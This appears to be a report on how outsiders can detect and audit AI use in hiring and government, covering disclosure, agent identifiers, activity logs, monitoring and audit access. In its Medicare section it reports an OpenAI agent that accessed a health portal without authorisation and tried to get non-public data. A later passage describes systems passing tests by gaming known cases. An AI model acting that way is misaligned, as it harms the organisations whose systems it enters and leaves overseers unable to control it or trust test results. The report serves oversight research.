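The right covers only fully automated decisions, so it still depends on how much the output counts in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This stops a scoring company from claiming that only the lender decides. But the person still has to ask, and the Austrian customer could ask because she knew the refusal was based on a credit check.

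### What disclosure costs the discloser

An organisation could give good notices without being legally required to, but people might trust it less as a result. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments comparing trust in those who disclosed using AI with trust in those who did not. Participants consistently had less trust in the disclosers, who included professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. Trust ratings were about 16 percent lower for a professor who disclosed using AI in grading and about 20 percent lower for a graphic designer who disclosed using it.

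The penalty for disclosing AI use remained when the researchers changed the wording of the disclosure and when they described it as mandatory. It was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. People whose AI use was exposed by someone else were penalized more than those who disclosed it voluntarily.

So an employer's incentive to stay silent depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in an employer by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. Silence then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three (16 ÷ 24). The 24 is invented, but the students' long searches and DCWP's single finding suggest that the real chance of exposure in New York is far below two in three. Employers with the most to explain would have the strongest reason to stay silent.

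A general duty to disclose should weaken this incentive. If every hospital that scores applications has to say so, being honest no longer makes a hospital look worse than its competitors. The experiments don't test this directly, since they compared people who disclosed using AI with people who disclosed nothing, and most concerned people's use of AI in their own work, not an employer's screening of applicants. Lower trust also doesn't always harm the public. An applicant who learns that a person may never read her application has good reason to trust the process less.

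### Who acts on a notice

The most serious objection to relying on notice is that it leaves enforcement to the person with the least time and power. Dana would have to find the notice, understand it and object, and then do the same for every other job she applies for. In New York, if the employer offers no alternative, her only way to avoid the tool is not to apply. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to DCWP under the law when they published. Even a well-informed applicant sees only her own case, so she could not tell that a tool opened the applications of three times as many men as women.

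This is a good argument against relying on notice alone, but investigators can use disclosures too. The 32 companies that DCWP and the Comptroller reviewed came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, had compiled from published audits. A notice that no applicant reads can likewise give an investigator a place to start. Investigators could find notices more easily if employers also had to file them centrally, as both teams of researchers recommend for the audits. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register a valid audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool.

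Others can also complain on behalf of the people affected. According to Legal 500, the POWER Act, a bill that New York's mayor announced in October 2026, would let individuals, workers and small businesses sue over unlawful practices, and let non-profit groups sue on behalf of the public. If it passes and the courts apply it to hiring tools, a non-profit group could sue hospital D without waiting for a rejected applicant to come forward. The group would still need some evidence that the hospital used a tool.

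## General-purpose models, built-in features and agents since 2023

Registers and notices depend on somebody in an organisation deciding to use AI for a task, or at least noticing its use. Since 2023, organisations have often started using general-purpose models without such a decision. A vendor builds a model into a product that the customer wanted for something else, or an employee opens a chatbot in a browser. AI agents can also act on the systems of organisations that never chose to use AI.

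Suppose Dana's hospital group never bought a screening product, and the recruiter reads applications in an ordinary records program. Then an update adds a three-sentence AI summary to the top of each application. Within a week, the recruiter is reading the summaries first and skipping any application whose summary looks weak. AI now affects who gets an interview, but nobody wrote a specification, signed a contract or asked the security team for approval. Those are the steps at which an organisation would normally ask whether its software contains AI.

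### Features that arrive with other software

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes agency-directed purchases, in which a US federal agency sets out to buy AI, from *vendor-driven* ones, in which the vendor offers AI that the agency did not specifically ask for. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it came with a customer support chatbot. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra, not in response to any requirement.

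Agencies can get new capabilities faster this way. But a contract for maintenance software may contain no terms about AI, and GAO warns that this raises the risk of unexpected costs and of *model drift*, a decline in a model's reliability over time. Contract terms can also fall short when an agency sets out to buy AI. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used an existing contract to buy generative AI that helps write local disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. Officials said that the existing terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award.

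GAO's evidence shows that vendor-driven AI exists but not how common it is. Its staff chose 13 acquisitions at four agencies for variety and studied them in depth. They found most of the civilian ones through public inventories and news reports, and the military ones through a classified list of AI activities, so an AI feature that nobody had noticed could hardly have been included. The chatbot also came with a new purchase, whereas the hospital group's summaries came in an update to a program it already had. The tax agency's experience is a better guide to what officials can miss, because its officials had not known that ID.me, their identity-checking contractor, used AI.

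One remedy is a contract term that requires vendors to give notice before they add an AI feature and to leave it switched off until the customer approves it. Someone at the hospital group would then have to decide whether to use the summaries, and that decision could trigger a register entry or a notice to applicants. The term would need to define which features it covers, or a vendor could call the summaries a "smart preview" and give no notice. It would also do little for software the hospital group already has under older contracts.

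### Staff who use general tools on their own

A recruiter can paste a CV into ChatGPT and ask for a percentage match, as one of Surati and colleagues' interviewees did, without waiting for a vendor to update its software. Unless her employer monitors her computer, it may find out only if she mentions it, and she has reasons not to. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. She may also expect her manager to ban the tool or give her more work.

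The UK's register leaves out such ad hoc use. This is sensible for meeting notes, since no department could list every question its staff put to a chatbot. But an official can use the same assistant to summarise a benefits claim, and that summary may affect the claimant's income.

An employer can instead supply an approved tool. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to several companies' models for chat and administrative support. An inventory can list the platform, but a single entry can't describe everything staff use it for. At 11 agencies, inventory entries for generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Total AI entries at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110, so generative AI accounted for nearly half of the increase. These counts include only the uses that agencies reported, and GAO picked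 agencies that had already reported some generative AI.

An employer or researcher could survey staff about unreported AI use, but the result depends heavily on the wording. The question "Have you used AI at work without telling your employer?" groups someone who corrected her spelling with a permitted tool with someone who let a chatbot reject applicants. The question also misses a recruiter who doesn't realise that AI wrote the summaries on her screen. A better questionnaire would have separate questions on which tool was used, for what task, whether the employer allowed it and whether anyone else knew.

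People who hide their use from a manager may also hide it in a survey. A method called *randomised response* gives people some protection when they answer sensitive questions. Suppose the hospital group asks 1,000 employees whether they have used a chatbot for work in the past month without telling their manager. Each employee first tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true.

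About 500 employees will say "yes" because of the coin. If 620 say "yes" in all, the other 120 must come from the 500 or so who answered honestly:

share with unreported use = (0.62 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 24 percent.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, compared with less than three for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. The method also fails if employees don't trust the coin and say "no" regardless. At best, the hospital group learns that it has a good deal of unreported use, and somebody still has to find out which tasks are involved.

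### What a model's developer can see

Even when employers can't see how their staff use a model, the company that runs the model for others, here called the *host*, receives every input and produces every output on its own computers. The host is often the developer, but it can also be a cloud company or another business that has licensed the model.

In Dana's original case, the language model's host receives two requests about her, each with a question, her answer and an instruction to mark it. Anyone reading them would recognise a job application, so the host could work out the task even if the vendor had never described it. But the requests might not name the hospital group, and they don't show how much the marks count.

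Hosts have also promised many customers not to look at their data. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes services that keep no logs of inputs or outputs, let customers delete logs after a time, or keep data within the customer's own part of a cloud service. Some hosts that offered no logging still automatically checked incoming requests for abuse. GSA's contract terms for USAi likewise limit vendors' access to what federal staff type into the chatbots.

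These promises protect applicants as well as businesses. Dana would probably not want a software company's staff to read her answers. But the promises also mean that the developer knows less about where its model is used.

| How the model reaches the user | What the developer can normally see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | The account, the requests and the replies | What the user does with a reply |
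| A vendor's product that sends requests to the developer | The vendor's account, the requests and the replies | Often the vendor's customer, and the effect on the result |
| The same product under a no-logging agreement | Whatever automatic checks flag at the time | The text of past requests |
| A copy that the user has downloaded | Nothing | All use of the copy |

Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have used software to sort samples of chatbot conversations by task, and have published the results. These studies can show that many people use a chatbot for writing or programming, without requiring anyone to read the conversations. They are much less useful for finding deployments, because a request to make a paragraph clearer looks the same whether it comes from a student or from an official who is refusing a visa.

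The public sees only what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models) on how much they disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions on subjects including usage data and monitoring, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Because the questions and companies changed, the average could have fallen even if no company became more secretive.

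Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares nine US companies with four from elsewhere. The US companies scored higher on average but also had the two lowest scores. The difference between the groups came from the part of the index on what happens after release, which includes disclosures about usage data, measured impact and ways to hold the company to account. A low score in this part could mean that a company has no usage data or that it has plenty and keeps it private. An outside examiner would need to know which, because a company can only hand over records it has.

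### When anyone can download the model

A model's weights are the fitted numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. (They are unrelated to the four weights in Dana's total.) When a developer releases them openly, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. If Dana's vendor ran its own copy, her answers would never reach the developer.

The developer then can't log requests, watch for misuse or make the copy identify itself. It also can't withdraw a faulty version from people who already have it, or tell them about the fault unless they have left contact details. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data, since one company may serve millions of people from a single copy while many copies sit unused.

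After an open release, the vendor could still log each request, and the hospital group could still know which applications its recruiter opened. Anyone, including an outside examiner, could study the weights without the developer's permission, and Dana's answers could stay on the hospital group's own computers. The main loss is that no central company can say roughly who uses the model and for what, so an investigator would have to start from the organisations that use it, as the ICO did with hiring tools.

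Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee disclosure about training, risks or downstream use, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article on the 2025 index. Still, open release and disclosure tend to go together. The index's page reports that the five developers with openly released models outscored the eight without on every part of the index. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, all prominent developers of open models, scored in the bottom half.

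Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help fill the gap. Running very large numbers of AI agents takes a lot of computing power, so these companies could notice users who do it and ask what safeguards they have in place. This might reveal a large operation, but not a hospital that runs a small model on its own machine. A few companies dominate the market for rented computing, so Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

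### Estimating AI writing across many texts

Some AI use leaves traces in public documents, and researchers can measure it there without help from the employer or the developer. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, did this for four kinds of text in English:

- 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator;
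- 537,413 corporate press releases;
- 304.3 million job postings from LinkedIn;
- 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams.

They used a whole collection's vocabulary to estimate what share of it came from a language model, without trying to classify individual texts.

The method needs samples of human and AI writing for comparison. For the human sample, Liang and colleagues took texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the AI sample, they had a language model reduce human texts to bullet points and then expand the points into full texts. The subjects stayed the same, so differences in vocabulary would reflect the writer more than the topic.

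Take an invented word, *velorous*, that appears in 2 percent of human sentences and 10 percent of AI sentences. In a new collection it appears in 4 percent of sentences. If α is the AI share of the sentences, then

4 = 10 × α + 2 × (1 − α), so α = (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.25.

A quarter of the sentences would come from AI. The full method looks for the share that best fits many words together, so an author who favors one word has little effect.

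The estimates rose quickly a few months after ChatGPT appeared and levelled off in late 2023. By August 2024 the AI share of the complaints was 17.7 percent. Among press release distributors, the highest share in September 2024 was 23.8 percent, on Newswire. Across all job postings it was only 3 to 4 percent. It was much higher among firms that posted at most two vacancies a year, reaching 14.1 percent for those founded since 2015, but these small firms account for less than half a percent of all postings.

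Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures whose AI share they knew, from 0 to 25 percent. The estimates were never off by more than 3.3 percentage points, but in the published results they were always too high, even for collections with no AI text. They could have corrected for this by finding which known mixture would have produced each estimate, but they did not.

| Texts | Latest estimate | Estimate for purely human texts | Share after correction |
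|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 17.7% | 1.8% | about 16% |
| Newswire press releases | 23.8% | 2.3% | about 21% |
| UN press releases | 13.7% | 2.5% | about 11% |

The correction has little effect on the overall results, but it matters for small figures. The 3.1 percent estimate for UN press releases in early 2023 would correspond to an AI share of about half a percent. The published margins of error, mostly a few tenths of a percentage point for these three kinds of text, don't cover this bias because they only measure how much the result varies between samples.

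Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound, since the method can miss AI text that a person has heavily edited or that closely resembles human writing. But the method overestimated the AI share in tests, so the true share could be lower than the estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the two comparison samples, as the *velorous* example shows. Suppose people have picked up the word from reading AI text and now use it in 3 percent of their own sentences. The same 4 percent then implies an AI share of 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. If editors instead delete the word so often that only 6 percent of AI sentences still contain it, the share is 50 percent.

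This also makes the levelling-off hard to interpret. Perhaps everyone who wanted to use AI for such texts was doing so by late 2023, or perhaps newer models and more careful users left fewer traces. The figures are also old, since the job postings end in October 2023 and the other texts in August or September 2024.

Someone in Dana's position can use the method to answer only a small part of the first question. It can show that AI wrote or revised a good deal of the text in a large group of job adverts, but not which adverts, which model the employers used or whether they also used AI to judge applicants. A share of 25 percent could mean that a quarter of employers generated whole adverts or that every employer had AI rewrite a quarter of the sentences. The method is useful mainly as a check on other evidence. If every employer in a sector denied using AI but the estimate for their adverts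 was 20 percent, some of the denials would probably be wrong.

### Agents that act on other people's systems

In the cases so far, the AI affected the work of the organisation that had it. An AI agent can also affect an organisation that has no connection with its developer or user. Suppose Dana asks an agent to apply for clerks' jobs. It opens the hospital group's careers site, fills in the form and uploads her CV. The hospital group has not deployed this AI, and its website may record the agent as just another visitor.

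Chan and colleagues define *visibility* as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They assess three kinds of measures that could provide it.

An *agent identifier* lets others know that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. Dana's agent could send the careers site a line of text with each request, containing the name of the company that runs the agent and a number for that particular copy. The identifier's designers would have to decide which actions carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is present. It could also link to an *agent card*, which might list the underlying model, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people or companies responsible for the agent.

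Software that visits a website usually sends a line of text identifying itself, but that text can be false. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods to prove where an agent comes from. In one common arrangement, the company that runs the agent signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature with a matching public key, so someone who copied the company's name without having its secret key would fail the check.

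*Real-time monitoring* means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with other software because agents act too fast for people to follow. The host could stop Dana's agent if it tried to open a part of the site it had no permission to enter. Monitoring works best when the rules are clear. It can also combine information about many agents, which helps when actions that are harmless individually add up, such as 50,000 agents submitting applications at once and bringing down the site. Monitoring doesn't require keeping records, so it is more acceptable to customers who care about confidentiality.

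*Activity logs* are stored records of what an agent received and did. With them, an investigator can reconstruct an incident or notice harm that builds up slowly. Both the host and the website can keep them. The host's log contains Dana's instructions and everything the agent did, while the careers site's log contains only the agent's requests to that site. To connect the two logs, an investigator needs something that appears in both, such as an identifier.

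Detailed logs would reveal a great deal about people. If an agent handles Dana's job search, banking and medical appointments, its logs cover much of her life. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many records an examiner gets and how detailed they are. A regulator studying job applications might receive only totals, and would have to show a strong reason to see Dana's own log.

The measures work only if the host is willing to apply them. Someone who runs an agent on a private computer can leave out the identifier and keep no logs. Websites could refuse agents without a trusted identifier, at least for risky actions such as payments, but an agent can pass as a person using a browser. If a website receives no identified agents, its operator therefore can't tell whether no agents visited or only undeclared ones did, which is the problem of null compliance in another setting.

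Refusing unidentified agents could also give too much power to whoever decides which identifiers to trust. If only a few large companies could obtain trusted identifiers, people might have to use their agents even if the companies kept excessive logs. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for making identifiers cheap and widely available. They favour exploring voluntary standards first to learn where identifiers are useful, although criminals would presumably ignore such standards.

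They assessed these measures only on paper, and they call for further study instead of immediate adoption. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) goes further and urges governments to support standards for agent identifiers and to work with developers on analysing logs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents could be easier to oversee than people in one respect, because developers can design them to record everything they do. But it concludes that visibility into agents is still limited, partly because of their speed and scale. A common standard for agent identifiers would require hosts and websites to agree on the form of an identifier, who vouches for it and whom to contact when something goes wrong.

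### The Medicare portal

In 2026 an incident in Australia showed how long an organisation can remain unaware that an agent has acted on its systems. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawn from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

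| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access between about 4 and 5 am |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
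| 19 September | By this date, the prime minister's office and the national AI safety institute know |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident |

Some reports date the access to 18 June, which was still the date in universal time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The agency's security staff didn't see the report for almost 36 hours, because OpenAI had emailed it to an address for tip-offs from the public.

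The known harm was small. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

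The government's first account of the agent's other activity was probably too reassuring. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's interactions with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. One of these sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. The agent may have obtained only public information there, which is consistent with both accounts, but its attempt to get non-public data was not normal use.

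The case is a useful test of Chan and colleagues' three measures. OpenAI evidently kept enough records to reconstruct what had happened, but it found the incident only when it reviewed billions of agent runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Effective monitoring could have caught the agent in June. An identifier would not have stopped it, but if the portal had recorded one, the agency could have recognised a visit by an OpenAI agent in its own logs. If the identifier had come with a contact address and the agency's staff had been reading the logs, they could have questioned OpenAI in June.

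## What an outside examiner needs, and how systems can be built to supply it

OpenAI could reconstruct what its agent did in the Medicare portal because it had kept records of the run. Outside examiners depend on choices like this, which developers and deployers usually make long before anyone thinks of an investigation. If a product saves no log, examiners can't get one even with a court order.

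The principle that designers should plan for inspection predates ChatGPT. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued that accountability "must be part of the system's design from the start". They did not think publishing source code would be enough. Most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at. Even if an agency publishes the rule, a person can't tell from it whether the agency used that rule in her case.

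Testing a finished program has its own limits. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A designer can avoid much of this problem by writing a program that is easy to test, but an outside examiner who comes in later has to test the program as it was written.

### A sealed rule and a proof of its use

Agencies often want to keep a rule secret so that people can't adapt to it, as the Dutch government argued about SyRI. Kroll and colleagues' scheme lets an agency keep its rule secret and still prove it applied the same rule to everyone. It relies mainly on two tools from cryptography.

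A *commitment* is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. In a common version, the agency feeds the file containing its rule, together with a secret random number called the opening key, into a function H that produces a short string of characters:

commitment = H(rule, key).

The agency then publishes the string. Nobody can work back from it to the rule, and the agency can't feasibly find a different rule and key that give the same string, so it can't swap the rule later. The key matters when there are few possible rules. Suppose the vendor of Dana's screening product seals only its four weights. If outsiders know that the weights are positive multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, only 84 sets are possible. Without a key, anyone could run all 84 through the function and see which one gives the published string.

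A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the agency prove a statement about the sealed contents without opening the envelope. In a classic illustration, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without either revealing her wealth.

For Dana's application, the scheme would work like this:

1. Before the job opens, the vendor publishes commitment A, which seals the scoring rule.
2. When Dana applies, the product creates commitment B, which seals her four marks.
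3. It creates commitment C, which seals her total of 73.
4. It issues a proof that the rule in A, applied to the marks in B, gives the total in C.
5. If Dana sues, the vendor gives the judge the rule, the marks and the opening keys, and the judge checks them against the published strings.

Anyone can check the proof in step 4 without learning the weights or the marks. If every applicant's proof refers to the same A, the vendor used one rule for all of them. The vendor released A before the applications came in, so it can't have designed the rule to exclude Dana. It could still seal nonsense in step 1 or lose the key. The judge would then know that something was wrong but not what, and could assume the worst about the missing file. The proof in step 4 makes it less likely that the vendor sealed nonsense, since it can't produce the proof from a nonsense rule.

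Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. Programming errors and lax management led to incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners can face reprisals from people who think winning is a sign of having secretly worked for the United States. The lottery program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. Publishing the applications would have exposed people who wanted to keep their applications secret.

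In the redesigned lottery, the State Department would publish commitments that sealed its program and the applications. It would derive every random choice from one recorded number, the *seed*, so that an auditor could repeat the draw exactly. The seed would combine a number the department had fixed in advance with others drawn at a public ceremony, so that officials could not try seeds until a favourite won. Each applicant could then check a proof that the sealed program and applications gave the announced result, and an auditor could open the program to see whether it followed the law.

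The article presents this as a design, without the full technical analysis. One known weakness is that officials could add invented applicants to the sealed list and give a winning place to anyone they liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that the list contains no such entries.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the rule is fair or that the inputs are true. The same method can prove some other properties, such as that a credit score would not change if the applicant's gender were reversed, but somebody has to choose a property that fits the dispute. That property would not have helped in Loomis's case, because the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and gender could affect his score on either account.

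The proof would confirm Dana's 73, but it would not show that the recruiter stopped reading after 40 applications, because no program applied that rule. For that, she would need an ordinary record of which applications the recruiter opened.

### Matching questions to materials

What an examiner can learn depends partly on the kind of access she has. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

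- *Black-box access* lets an examiner send inputs and see outputs.
- *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internal values, such as the probabilities of the words it might have produced.
- *White-box access* opens the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input), and lets the examiner retrain a copy.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documents and details of its deployment.

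The first three kinds of access go progressively deeper into the model. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an examiner can have a lot of it without any access to the model itself.

The table matches common questions to the material that would answer them. The last column shows what a developer or deployer has to do in advance so that the material exists.

| Examiner's question | Material that answers it | Access | Design choice |
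|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI handle this case, and which version? | A log entry linking the case to a product and model version | Outside-the-box | Automatic logging and tamper-evident version records |
| What task did it do? | The instructions, input and output | Outside-the-box | Storage of each full request and reply |
| How much did the output weigh? | The first output, the final decision, and what staff opened or changed | Outside-the-box | Retained drafts and a record of staff actions |
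| Would a different input have changed the output? | Repeat runs with one detail changed | Black-box | A test interface, with old versions still available |
| How often does it go wrong? | Many runs on representative cases | Black-box | A test interface without tight limits on use |
| How close was it to another answer? | The probabilities behind the output | Grey-box | An interface that returns probabilities |
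| Does it have faults that ordinary tests miss? | Weights, activations and a copy to retrain | White-box | A protected room or computing environment |
| Where did a fault come from? | Training data, code and design documents | Outside-the-box | Dated records of data and decisions, and a protected place to read them |
| Did everyone get the same rule? | Commitments and proofs | Published material only | Commitments built into the program |

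The first three rows cover the four questions about Dana's application, and none of these questions requires access to the language model. One log entry could hold her application number, the versions of the product and the model, the instructions, her answers, the marks, the total and her rank. A second entry would show whether the recruiter opened her application. Both entries are *deployment records*, which an organisation keeps while a system is in use.

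Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for access to deployment records without the model's internals. In Casper and colleagues' terms, which this report uses, such records are outside-the-box material. A company that promises an examiner "grey-box access" could therefore mean either the hospital group's logs or the model's word probabilities.

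### What each kind of access can establish

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself. An examiner can easily repeat a test, try situations that have not yet arisen, and use the same method whatever is inside the system. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the examiner tests the version in use, with the same instructions and filters. The argument applies to judging how a system behaves, not to finding out where it is used. For that purpose, the vendor's log could show that a language model marked Dana's answers even if the examiner never sent the model a request.

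Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests are useful, but they think rigorous audits need more. A black-box examiner can't study the parts of a system separately, so she may not be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. She also can't rely on the model's explanations, because language models' accounts of their decisions tend not to match how they made them. If she asked the model why it gave Dana's second answer 60 marks, she would get a plausible explanation that is little evidence of the actual reason.

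Grey-box access could show how easily that mark might have been different. Suppose the model's internal values show a 40 percent probability of writing "60" and a 35 percent probability of writing "65". A mark of 65 would have got her application read, so the rejection was close to a matter of chance. A black-box examiner could estimate the same probabilities by repeating the request several hundred times, if the vendor still had that version of the model.

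With white-box access, an examiner can search for failures much more efficiently, because she can calculate how each small change to an input would push the output towards a failure instead of guessing which inputs to try. She can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

White-box access can sometimes give evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box tests, an examiner can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. If the examiner couldn't infer users' politics from the model's internal values, that would be stronger evidence that the model can't adjust to them. But methods for reading those values are still imperfect, so the examiner may have missed information that was there.

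Outside-the-box material helps an examiner decide where to look. If she learns that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's training examples, she can test for the biases that group might introduce. If she has reports of the developer's own tests, she can avoid repeating them. Design documents can show whether the developer knew about a fault and chose to ignore it, which no test of the model could reveal.

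In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that outside audits of the leading systems had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found some improvement, such as access to the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. But outside evaluators still often got little technical information and only days to do their work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

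Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as part of access, along with the model and information about it. They propose three levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results.

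In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, how far an auditor has to take the company's word. They define four assurance levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, AAL-4, she can rule out significant deception by the company. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from wider auditing, but their low rating of current practice is unflattering to those organisations.

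Both 2026 papers are about the dangers of the most capable models, not finding where people use them. An examiner could have AL3 access to the model behind Dana's marks and never learn that the hospital group existed. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to examine the whole company as well as the model, by interviewing staff and reviewing governance records and the company's internal use of AI. A deployer such as the hospital group would need a similar examination of its own.

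### What 1,000 clean tests can show

Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 applications through the screening product and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the applications are a random sample of real ones, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^1,000. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003.

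The examiner can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent. That limit allows about 3,000 errors in a million decisions. For any large number *n* of clean tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so she would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

The calculation also depends on the sample being representative. If the product gave zero marks to any answer containing a certain accented letter, and 1 applicant in 2,000 used that letter, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 applicants would include none of them is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61 percent. The examiner would therefore probably miss the fault.

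If the fault lay in the product's ordinary code, an examiner who could read the code might find it in minutes and confirm it with one test. Kroll and colleagues point out that, in general, one test can stand for a whole class of inputs if an analyst can show from the code that the program treats them all alike. A language model has no readable line of code for each letter, so the examiner would need other clues, such as gaps in the training data or complaints from applicants.

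To draw a representative sample, she needs to know what real applications look like, and the best source is the hospital group's own records. A good black-box test can therefore require outside-the-box access. The result is also a poor guide to what happens when people choose inputs to cause a failure, since those inputs aren't a random sample.

A system may also behave differently during a test. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat an emissions test. An AI developer who knows the test cases could likewise correct the answers to those cases and leave the underlying fault in place. An examiner can reduce this risk by keeping the test cases secret and comparing the test results with logs from ordinary use.

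### A welfare model that journalists rebuilt

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model shows what outsiders can learn when an agency has kept its files and hands them over. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that since 2018 the city had automatically placed thousands of welfare recipients with high scores under investigation, and hundreds had lost their benefits. The model scored people using details such as their addresses, mental health history and hobbies. The city paused it in 2021, after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results.

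Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wanted the training data, model file and code of a welfare algorithm. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, with appeals in almost all of them. Getting the materials for the Rotterdam experiment took nearly two years. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) calls this "epically, mythically difficult".

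According to the journalists' article with WIRED, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, Rotterdam gave them the model, its training data and its user manuals. This combination of white-box and outside-the-box access let them rebuild the system and see how it scored people. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, and that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch affected the score.

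The model file let the journalists calculate scores without the city's help. They also had anonymised data about the city's inhabitants (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), so they could test the model on realistic cases. A list of the model's variables would have shown that it considered gender, but not how changing only a person's gender affected their score.

The city could have tested for this itself, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. An outside examination can therefore find faults that the deployer had the materials to find but never looked for.

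The files were less useful for explaining individual investigations. To establish that a particular woman was investigated because of her score, an examiner would need her score at the time, the version of the model that produced it and the city's file on her case. Lighthouse Reports reported for months in affected communities to learn what the investigations did to people, according to its account for the Pulitzer Center.

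### A police report without its first draft

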